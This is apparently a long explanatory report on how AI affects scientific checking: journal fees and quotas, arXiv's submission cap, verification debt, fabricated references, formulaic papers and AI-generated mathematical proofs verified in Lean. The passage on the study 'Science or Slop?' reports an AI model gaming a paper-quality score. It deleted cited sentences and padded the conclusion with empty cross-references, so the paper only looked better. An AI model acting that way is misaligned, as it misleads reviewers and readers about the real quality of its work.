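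- **Editors who adjust the depth of review.** Most journals seek about the same number of reviewers whatever a paper's scope. Where editors already treat the papers they send out much alike, cheap production has less of a distinction to erode.
- **Other kinds of checking.** V counts only what peer review establishes. Scientists also verify results by replicating them, using them and arguing about preprints, so V could fall without an equal fall in research progress.

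The model's account of reviewers has some support. In a survey by Tite and Schroter, cited by Achim, people gave a paper's expected contribution to its field as one of their main reasons for agreeing to review it. But the ScholarOne figures show no clear withdrawal by reviewers up to 2024.

A fall in verified knowledge would not necessarily leave society worse off. Achim measures total welfare as the value of verified knowledge minus the cost of producing the research and the cost of reviewers' time. Suppose verified knowledge is worth 100, production costs 40 and reviewing costs 20, so welfare is 40. If AI halves the production cost, while the value of verified knowledge falls to 95 and reviewing costs fall to 19, welfare rises to 56. Researchers would establish less, but at a much lower cost, and could use the time they saved for something else. By the same measure, reviewers may spend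 too little or too much time reviewing, because they respond to the average value of an hour's reviewing rather than to what one more hour would add.

### Charging for submission and review

If AI has made papers so easy to produce that the effort no longer deters weak researchers, journals could deter them with a fee instead. Achim shows that a submission fee that rises with the paper's scope can do this. In the example with two researchers, once production takes almost no effort, a journal could charge extra for broad papers, and any surcharge worth between about 0.05 and 0.14 of a confirmed idea would deter the weak researcher and still leave the strong one better off paying it. AI can't lower the surcharge as it lowers the effort of production, and the journal would no longer need to demand excessive scope.

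A flat fee can discourage people from submitting at all, but it gives a weak researcher no reason to choose a narrow paper over a broad one, because it costs the same for both. Existing fees are mostly flat. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, surveyed 500 economics journals and found that 113 (22.6%) charge for submission. The median fee is $143. Of the 50 highest-ranked journals, 68% charge, compared with 2% of the 50 lowest-ranked.

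Fourie also explains why one journal's fee may do little for reviewers elsewhere. Waiting also deters submissions, because authors can submit a paper to only one journal at a time. Suppose publishing in a top journal is worth $10,000 to an author, sending the paper straight to the next journal down is worth $6,000, and the chance of acceptance at the top is 10%. Trying the top journal first has an expected gain of 10% of the $4,000 difference, or $400. If months of waiting cost the author $300, the attempt is still worth $100, but a fee of $143 would prevent it. The fee saves the top journal's reviewers some work. But if the author sends the paper to an equally selective journal that charges nothing, just as many people review it. The total demand for reviewers falls only if authors give up, make fewer attempts, or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

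Long waits and fees both discourage long shots, and one can partly replace the other. A journal that uses AI to speed up its decisions therefore makes long shots more attractive, and may need a higher fee to keep its queue the same length. Fees also favor authors who value an attempt highly, whether or not their papers are good. A junior researcher who needs one publication to keep a job may readily pay to submit a weak paper, while others can't afford to submit a strong one. Fourie cites a study by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan which found that fees narrow the choice of journals for accounting and finance researchers with fewer resources. In the census, 88 journals report waivers for authors in low-income countries.

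A more radical remedy is to let authors buy reviewing time. In Achim's version, authors pay reviewers for every hour spent on their paper. Suppose one unit of review depth costs 0.1 of a confirmed idea. The strong researcher, whose ideas are sound 60% of the time, would buy a depth of about 1.8, enough to confirm 83% of sound ideas. The weak researcher would buy about 0.7, enough to confirm half. Each stops when more review is no longer worth the price, so reviewing time goes where it confirms the most, and the editor doesn't need to know which researcher is stronger. Under this arrangement, making papers cheaper to produce can't reduce total welfare.

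The result depends on the assumption that authors gain only from the truth of their ideas. An author who pays the reviewers and wants the paper accepted would look for lenient ones. Achim points out that paying reviewers by the hour or by the report rewards neither care nor thoroughness, so a journal would also have to judge the quality of the reviews.

### Letting authors choose their own best papers

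Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, argues that a quota on how many papers each author can submit makes authors screen their own work, as well as reducing the number of papers. An author who has ten drafts and may submit only two will submit the two best. Editors then benefit from the author's private knowledge of the drafts without having to read the other eight or detect AI.

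Suppose the quality of drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an author has M drafts and submits the best K, their average quality is expected to be:

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

With no limit, authors submit everything and the average is 0.5. With a limit of two, the average is 0.70 if the author has four drafts to choose from, 0.86 with ten, and 0.93 with twenty. Under a quota, making drafts easier to produce can therefore improve what reviewers see, assuming the extra drafts are as good on average as the earlier ones. Worse drafts do no harm as long as authors can recognise them and leave them out.

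Authors only need to know which of their papers are better. This helps because they are bad at judging how good each paper is. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where the typical author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 25% of papers got in. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

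Lawford compares a quota with a flat fee that produces the same number of reviews. If the fee deterred all authors equally, it would work better than the quota, because someone with five excellent drafts could submit all five and someone with none could submit nothing. If each author had ten drafts and there were enough reviewers for two drafts per author, the average quality would be 0.90 under the fee and 0.86 under the quota. But a fee deters some authors more than others, so some submit mediocre work while others hold back good work. In the simplest version of the model, the quota does at least as well as the fee once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee reaches about 15% of the average.

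The fee can become much less fair as papers become easier to produce. As drafts multiply, the fee has to rise to keep the number of reviews constant, and eventually it excludes some people. Suppose that reviewers can handle two papers per author, and that half of the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to fees as the other half. Once everyone has 12 drafts, the more sensitive half submit nothing. The average quality of the reviewed papers is then 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a quota that lets everyone submit two.

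A quota does not solve the problem in Achim's model. It uses authors' knowledge of which of their own papers are best, but the editor still doesn't learn which authors are good, and a weak researcher's best paper may be worse than a strong researcher's fifth-best. The total can still grow as more people submit, and authors can send their surplus papers to places without a limit. They may also combine several results into one paper, which takes longer to review. If they can't rank their own work, the quota reduces the number of papers without improving their quality.

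Several journals adopted submission quotas in 2026. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* set an annual limit per author in July, after submissions tripled in a year. *The Accounting Review* allows eight new papers per author in any 24 months. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit every listed author to three submissions a year. *California Management Review* already had caps, found them insufficient, and added a fee in September.

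### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv does not peer-review the preprints it hosts. Its volunteer moderators, about 300 people, check only that submissions meet minimum standards. Since 1 October 2026, nobody has been able to submit more than two papers in a calendar month. The limit covers all subjects together. theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised the rule on the social network Mastodon, notes that rejected submissions count towards it, but papers that a co-author submits do not. A separate limit of three active submissions at any one time dates from 2024.

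Good papers are harder to find because researchers now submit many more papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. Most of the second increase is very recent, as arXiv averaged about 23,700 submissions a month in 2025. The September 2026 submissions came to about 135 for each moderator and generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

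Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it works out what good practice with AI looks like and improves its moderation tools.

Other preprint servers have gone further, and so has arXiv in one field. The Decoder reported that arXiv had begun requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to be peer reviewed before it posted them, after a surge of articles that AI had probably written. SocArXiv, a server for social science, stopped taking new papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and encourage people to publish such papers elsewhere. Both measures exclude papers by type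 or topic, however good they are, whereas the monthly cap lets authors choose which papers to hold back.

The biologist and open-science advocate Avasthi (2026) accepts that arXiv is under pressure but objects to its cap. In Avasthi's view, the cap ties the growth of the scientific record to how much time volunteers can spare rather than how much science people are doing. Someone working with AI agents and automated laboratory equipment can now go from a question to a result in days, and this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

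Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, argues the opposite, that publishing is not the same as progress and that slowing it down might improve what people publish. Cutts compares the cap to a pen pal app that deliberately delays letters. Cutts thought harder about what to write because a correction would take days to arrive, and received few enough letters to give each one proper attention.

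The cap probably doesn't restrict most researchers, since it allows 24 papers a year and the arXiv authors in Kusumegi and colleagues' study averaged fewer than three in 2022. Avasthi's objection applies to a small group today, but the group will grow if AI lets more people produce sound results every week. A permanent cap at this level would then hold back real findings, or at least force researchers to combine them into fewer papers.

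The cap is also easy to avoid. telescoper (2026), who writes the blog In the Dark, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Lawford identifies the same weakness. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* tries to prevent this by dividing the charge for each paper among its co-authors. arXiv's rule is strictest for a lone author who produces a paper a week with AI, because that person has nobody to take turns with.

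Lawford's argument for quotas applies only to authors who have more papers than the limit allows. If the limit is two a month, someone with six drafts has to pick two, and readers may benefit from the selection. But most authors have no more than two papers to submit in a month, so the limit gives them no reason to hold back the weaker one.

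## What happens when the checking is not done

A scientist who has no time to check an AI result can use it anyway. That saves time now, but if the result is wrong, the error mostly harms whoever builds on it later. Any slowdown may appear only years afterwards, in somebody else's project.

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use "verification debt" to mean the postponed checking that still has to happen before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. The claim may well be true, but nobody has established that yet. The debt begins when someone bases another claim or decision on the unchecked one. A researcher can keep a hundred untested AI suggestions in a notebook without any risk, as long as they are labelled as untested.

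Celik and Al-Hashimi admit that the metaphor has limits. Science never puts every statement beyond doubt, and research would stop if scientists tried. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest checking only what the next important decision depends on.

### One claim, from draft to correction

Suppose a biologist asks AI to summarise the literature on a kidney disease. The summary states that patients have high levels of a certain protein, but the study it cites was done on mice. The debt begins only when the biologist designs an experiment around the protein, not while the statement is just in their notes.

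The biologist's paper on the experiment repeats the statement and its citation. Reviewers now have to check it, with less time than the biologist had and less knowledge of how the project developed. If they don't open the mouse study, the statement enters the literature. Other papers cite the biologist for it, and later papers cite those. The statement then seems to have many independent sources, though they all go back to one misreading.

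Eventually someone reads the mouse study and notices the error. By then other conclusions depend on the biologist's paper and nobody has a list of them, so correcting the paper is not enough. Celik and Al-Hashimi want research teams to keep a map that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests, and records who has checked the claim. When a claim fails, everything that depends on it would go back for review. They have not yet tested whether the map saves more time than it takes to maintain.

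Everyone in such a chain can have a good reason not to check. As Ma points out in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, an author has to set out the structure of an argument only once, but every reader who wants to verify the argument has to reconstruct that structure from the prose. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each team that builds on a wrong claim wastes 50 hours. The author could check it in 5 hours, while a reader would need 8. A reader who trusts the claim can expect to lose 5 hours (10% of 50), which is less than the 8 hours needed to check it, so readers sensibly skip the check. If 20 teams build on the claim, they can expect to lose 100 hours between them, which the author could have prevented with 5 hours of checking.

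Even careful authors can miss errors introduced by AI. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, described a near miss in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references, but overlooked one that the chatbot had invented, which a journal editor then queried.

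Topaz then led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. Invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Even then, at most 0.6% of papers contained one. But references are among the easiest parts of a paper to check, so an invented one suggests the authors may not have checked the harder parts either. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the affected papers, though many of those papers were probably recent.

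Correction is slow for outright fraud too. According to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, journals had retracted around 55,000 papers for various reasons, while people who screen the literature for fraud thought several hundred thousand fake papers might be in circulation. AI may slow correction further. 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a news report on "meaningless" AI-generated research in medical journals, says authors accused of fabrication now use AI to write long rebuttals, which editors presumably have to read.

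### Errors that have already entered the literature

Flawed results were spreading before language models came into wide use. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected more than 600 flawed machine-learning papers, according to their *Response to ASAP Request for Information*. One of the errors is training a model on data that also appear in its test. For example, if X-rays of the same patients are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the patients, and will do worse on new ones.

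In many cases, most of the papers surveyed were flawed. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a review by Roberts and colleagues of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19. Because of flawed methods, none had produced a clinically useful tool.

A collection of known errors shows that peer review let similar mistakes through in many fields, but it isn't enough to estimate the error rate for science as a whole. Testing a model on its own training data makes it look more accurate than it is, so more researchers may build on a flawed paper than on a sound one.

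Mass-produced papers are a more recent problem. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Spick, 2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES, a US national survey of health and nutrition, to link a single factor to a single health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by early October.

NHANES covers so many factors and conditions that many will appear linked by chance. Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of a factor and a condition, of which 50 are really linked, and use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If they detect 40 of the real links, they will also find about 48 false ones, so more than half of their findings will be wrong even if their calculations are correct. Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence when they run many tests. Spick found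 that the papers did not allow for the risk. A reviewer can't easily detect the problem, because a paper about one pair doesn't show how many others the researchers tested.

Degen and co-authors found a similar surge in papers based on the Global Burden of Disease Study, a database of estimates of illness and death around the world. They noticed it because these papers suddenly began citing one of their own, on a statistical method. In *Paper mill or paper mine?*, they examined 713 full texts to find out whether the cause was a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of mass-produced papers. They concluded that no single mill was behind the increase in papers from China. Many of the authors seem to have worked independently with the same resources. These may include a Guangzhou company's software, which combines AI writing tools with statistical packages built for mass-producing articles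 from public databases.

The team could not tell which authors had used the software, because more than 99% of them had not published their analysis code. Without the code, anyone checking one of these papers has to rebuild the analysis. The study traced where the papers came from, so it doesn't show how many are wrong.

Publishers do stop many papers of this kind. According to 康, Frontiers rejected over 12,000 manuscripts in a year because they were simple queries of public data, and more than 3,000 of those used NHANES. Frontiers now asks authors of such papers for a new experiment or additional data from their own institution.

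AI systems can also produce whole papers, including the experiments. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on similar problems. It looked for "scientific slop", where each part of a paper seems plausible but the reasoning connecting the parts fails. Its six measures together identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best detector based only on wording.

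This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it sounds. The most successful measure was right in 90.5% of pairs, but it only counts the sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to. The measure closest to testing an argument counts key claims that appear without supporting context before them. It was right in 58.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading journals or conferences had also accepted all the human-written papers, while the AI papers had passed no comparable filter. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing strong papers with average ones.

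Oh and colleagues also found that AI can improve a paper's scores without improving the paper. When they told a model which passages had scored badly, it deleted a repeated sentence along with the four citations in it. In another paper, it filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, and most of these references supported no particular claim. Revisions like these make a paper look better connected, which makes its gaps harder to notice.

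### Why unchecked results can feel checked

Researchers may not realise how much verification debt they have. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. In a Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, they explained how this might happen.

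People tend to think they understand something when someone else in their community does, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which people who used a search engine mistook access to knowledge for their own understanding, and in which students who answered test questions with AI overestimated their grasp of the subject. A scientist could likewise read a clear AI explanation of a result and feel no need to check it.

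Messeri and Crockett propose two more illusions. Scientists may have an illusion of exploratory breadth, thinking they are exploring every possible question when they are exploring only those that suit AI. They may also have an illusion of objectivity, believing that AI has no point of view or represents all points of view.

This argument doesn't depend on AI making factual errors, so better models would not necessarily solve the problem. But it is still a warning about what could happen. The research on search engines and students shows that people misjudge their own understanding, but it doesn't show that this has slowed science.

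Messeri and Crockett also compare science that relies on the same few AI models to a farm with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Suppose two laboratories ask the same model to write code for the same analysis, and it mishandles missing data in the same way both times. The second laboratory will appear to have replicated the first one's result when it has only repeated the mistake. Verification debt can therefore grow even as apparent confirmations increase.

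### A narrower range of topics

If scientists rely on the same tools, they could also end up asking the same questions. That would slow progress even if checking ensured that every published paper was correct, because the field could still neglect important questions.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this effect. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%, that had used AI. Most of the AI was machine learning from before ChatGPT, such as networks that classify images.

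Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan gave the senators rather different career figures from an earlier version of the study, so the size of the advantage evidently depends heavily on how it is measured.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took random batches of papers that used AI and papers that did not, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. They also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less if that work had used AI. This suggests that researchers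 were working on related problems without engaging much with each other's results.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish what caused these associations. Productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI, although the advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers. The narrower range may come from AI's need for data, since the team found that AI was most common on topics with plenty of data.

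The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, reports that the range of topics under investigation "shrinks by nearly 5%", and the study's own abstract uses similar wording, which makes the figure easy to misread as a decline over time. Adding a relatively narrow set of papers to the literature doesn't remove any topics from it. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if researchers abandon other topics for those that suit AI. They may be doing so, given the career advantages, but the figure doesn't measure that.

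AI can also broaden research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied what happened after AlphaFold predicted protein structures that nobody had worked out by experiment. Basic research on those proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using the predictions to help. Early-stage drug development had not yet moved towards the less-studied proteins.

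Language models might narrow research more than AlphaFold or older forms of machine learning did. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a post by the political scientist Henry Farrell on the blog Programmable Mutter, suggests that academic papers fall into genres, as pop songs do. When a kind of paper gets past reviewers, other researchers copy the formula, and language models are very good at reproducing formulas. Farrell's example is the survey experiment in political science, which is relatively easy to publish and, in his opinion, often adds little. Requarth cites a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays in which each additional human-written essay added more new ideas than each additional AI-generated one. Neither example shows how language models have affected the range of scientific research.

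A narrower range of topics could even make errors easier to find. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may help scientists replicate and extend one another's results. But this works best if the scientists read one another's papers, and judging by the 22% figure, those who build on AI research seem to do this less.

### Do weak papers matter if nobody uses them?

Some would reply that scientists ignore most weak papers, so having more of them may do little harm. Citation patterns support this. In Hao and colleagues' data, the most-cited 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations. Suppose 100 papers follow this pattern, teams build on them 100 times in total, and each error and each check takes as much work as in the earlier example.

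| | 22 most-used papers | Other 78 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Times that teams build on them | 80 | 20 |
| Hours for the authors to check them all | 110 | 390 |
| Expected hours lost if nobody checks | 400 | 100 |

Checking the most-used papers saves far more time than it takes, but checking the others takes almost four times as much time as it saves. It would therefore be sensible to leave many papers unchecked, as long as someone checks a paper once others start to rely on it.

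This reply is less convincing when people can't choose what to ignore. A systematic review is meant to include every study on a question, even those that nobody has cited. Suppose ten sound studies find on average that a food has no effect on the risk of a disease, and five formulaic ones find that it raises the risk by an average of 15%. A review that weights them equally will report a 5% increase that doesn't exist. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, warns that searches covering NHANES and similar databases now return much more noise. It advises reviewers to be wary of formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and studies with no preregistered plan. These checks protect the review but add to the reviewers' work.

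Kapoor and Narayanan warned that scientists who are short of time also overlook good papers. Citations are an imperfect guide to which papers people have examined closely, as Degen and co-authors discovered when formulaic papers began citing theirs. Errors in dull papers may last longest. Gizmodo (2026) reports a concern that an unremarkable fake finding is more likely to be published because it attracts less scrutiny. But fewer people are likely to build on a dull finding, which limits the damage.

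The size of the harm therefore depends on how much time scientists lose by building on unchecked errors, and none of these studies measures that. To estimate it, researchers could take papers known to be wrong, trace the projects that relied on them, and ask the teams how much work they had to abandon. Comparing papers from before and after the spread of language models would show whether the loss was growing, but would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

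AI could also help scientists do some of the checking that was skipped. Farrell describes how another political scientist, Andy Hall, used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to replicate one of his own earlier papers. Replication is valuable but tedious, and it brings little prestige, so people do too little of it. The job was unusually well suited to AI, because Hall knew the study thoroughly and the data were publicly available. The Global Burden of Disease papers would be harder to replicate, because hardly any of them come with published code.

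## Proofs and experiments: where checking is cheap and where it is slow

Hall could replicate a study with AI because the check needed only data and a computer. Mathematicians are often in the same position, since a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form. A biologist testing a drug has to wait for living cells to respond. AI has made ideas easy to produce in both fields, but checking has become much easier only in mathematics.

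### Two disproofs, one far easier to check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. The AI model Claude Fable had helped to find it. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. A quantity known as the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. The counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

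- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one point back to three different places, so none exists. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Checking the three points takes only school algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the example with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

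Explaining the example took more work. More than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel out, and nothing in the formulas shows why they should. By the next day Tao had a geometric explanation. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor. So multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic, but different pairs that are close together have different products as long as the two factors share no root. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map. Tao could verify by calculation that the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but had no fully satisfactory explanation of why.

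A disproof can also take a lot of work to check. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites this as a significant contribution AI made to mathematics on its own. The conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single arrangement can refute it, and a checker has to follow a general argument. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

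For its own collection of open problems, Epoch AI chose ones whose answers a computer program can test. This avoids the need to evaluate written proofs, which is "labor intensive and error-prone even for humans", according to a description of the project on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check every step and do much of the work that those nine mathematicians had to do.

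Suppose an author wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines an even number in Lean as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. Given two even numbers, m + m and n + n, the author must then supply a k for their sum. The right choice is m + n, and Lean confirms from the rules of arithmetic that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n). If the author chose m + 2n instead, Lean would reject the proof.

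Longer proofs work the same way. Each step must follow from a definition, a basic axiom or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the person or AI that wrote the proof. Authors can leave a gap to fill in later, or assume something without proving it, but Lean can list every gap and assumption that a theorem depends on.

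Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out "positive" when writing this in Lean, Lean would accept a disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. That would not disprove Fermat's theorem. A mistake can also make a theorem apply to nothing, for example by making its assumptions contradict one another. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and any new definitions it uses, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

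### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 major problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

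Checking all of this by hand would take far longer. If every problem needed nine readers, as Erdős's did, checking them all would take 3,348 readers. If one specialist could check each manuscript in a 40-hour week, the 722 manuscripts would still take about 28,900 hours, or 16 years of one person's full-time work. That is modest for the world's mathematicians, since 722 people could finish in a week. But each manuscript needs someone who knows its subject, and for some problems few people do.

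Formal proofs reduced this work considerably. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, and OpenAI promised to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours because of errors. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These are only the errors that people found in four days, after reading little of the material.

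Errors matter more when results depend on one another. One of the manuscripts concerns whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The 62-page argument for fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three arguments had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were would be 86%, and it would be lower for longer chains. Chains of formal proofs don't lose reliability in this way, so formal proof could become more valuable as AI builds new results on its own earlier ones.

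Leech and colleagues found that even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That can be a small job, as one of the most important results shows. It concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced, equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros whose location is in doubt lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's proof rules them out in the outer quarter. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library. Leech and colleagues think that leaves little room for a mistaken or rigged statement, and somebody else has already rerun the check.

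A stronger result arrived before most people could have read those 199 pages. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. The October result still matters for its methods and covers a wider family of functions. But anyone who put off reading it and relied on the Lean proof in the meantime would have lost little.

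### Proofs that nobody understands yet

OpenAI's release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, almost certainly no practical algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had understood it, or almost any of the other proofs.

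Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent years trying to prove the conjecture, told Aaronson that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Many citations were irrelevant, and the proof introduces a strange new code that she had never seen. When she asked the AI model Astra what one important component was for, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

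Other specialists understood the solutions more quickly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics. Readers who already know a proof's main idea have less to work out, so the time it takes to understand a proof probably depends a great deal on the reader.

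Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many earlier results assumed an unproved statement about the zeta function, and the October theorem makes them unconditional. Four other papers in the release cite it. But the ideas in a proof are often more useful than the theorem, because other people can adapt them to new problems. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many different uses for the ideas in the 372 results if they ever understand them. Until they do, the gain is smaller than it could be, unless AI models learn to apply the ideas themselves.

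In *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Luong, who leads a project there on AI for mathematics, calls the problem "proof indigestion". He expects AI to produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them and wants automated verification to become standard. That would deal with errors but would not by itself help people understand the proofs. OpenAI has promised to improve its papers' explanations and citations, and to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. If it does, it will pay for some of the work its results create for other people, which rarely happens in peer review.

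People also have to decide what a correct theorem means in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Nobody had to spend weeks looking for a mistake in the attack, but experts still had to work out whether it threatened encryption people rely on.

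In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the two main US standards. But the group expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep replacing older encryption. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Because of Lean, these experts did not need to spend a long time searching for errors and could start on the practical question at once.

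### Has checking slowed mathematics down?

The evidence from mathematics points strongly the other way. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Between June and early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Earlier evidence in the debate consisted mostly of paper counts. This count of solved problems comes much closer to measuring progress, and it compares mathematics done with AI to more than three decades of mathematics done with little or none. Even if half of the 32 solutions turned out to be wrong, mathematicians would still have resolved 16 of their most-discussed problems in six months, four times the earlier record for a year.

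Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check, but they made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The proportion in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372. Most of the AI results therefore needed either a formal proof or a careful reader.

The count is biased toward problems that suit AI, because papers mention famous problems most often and these tend to have a clear answer. The count also leaves out much of what mathematicians do, including building theories and deciding which questions are worth asking. If they neglected that work to read AI proofs, the loss would not appear for years. But the loss would have to be enormous to outweigh so many solved problems, and mathematicians are free to leave a proof unread.

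Checking has limited the gain from AI in mathematics, but it has not come close to causing a net slowdown. This is partly because a solved problem stays solved, and partly because computers can now do the most tedious checking.

### Why a conference asked for videos

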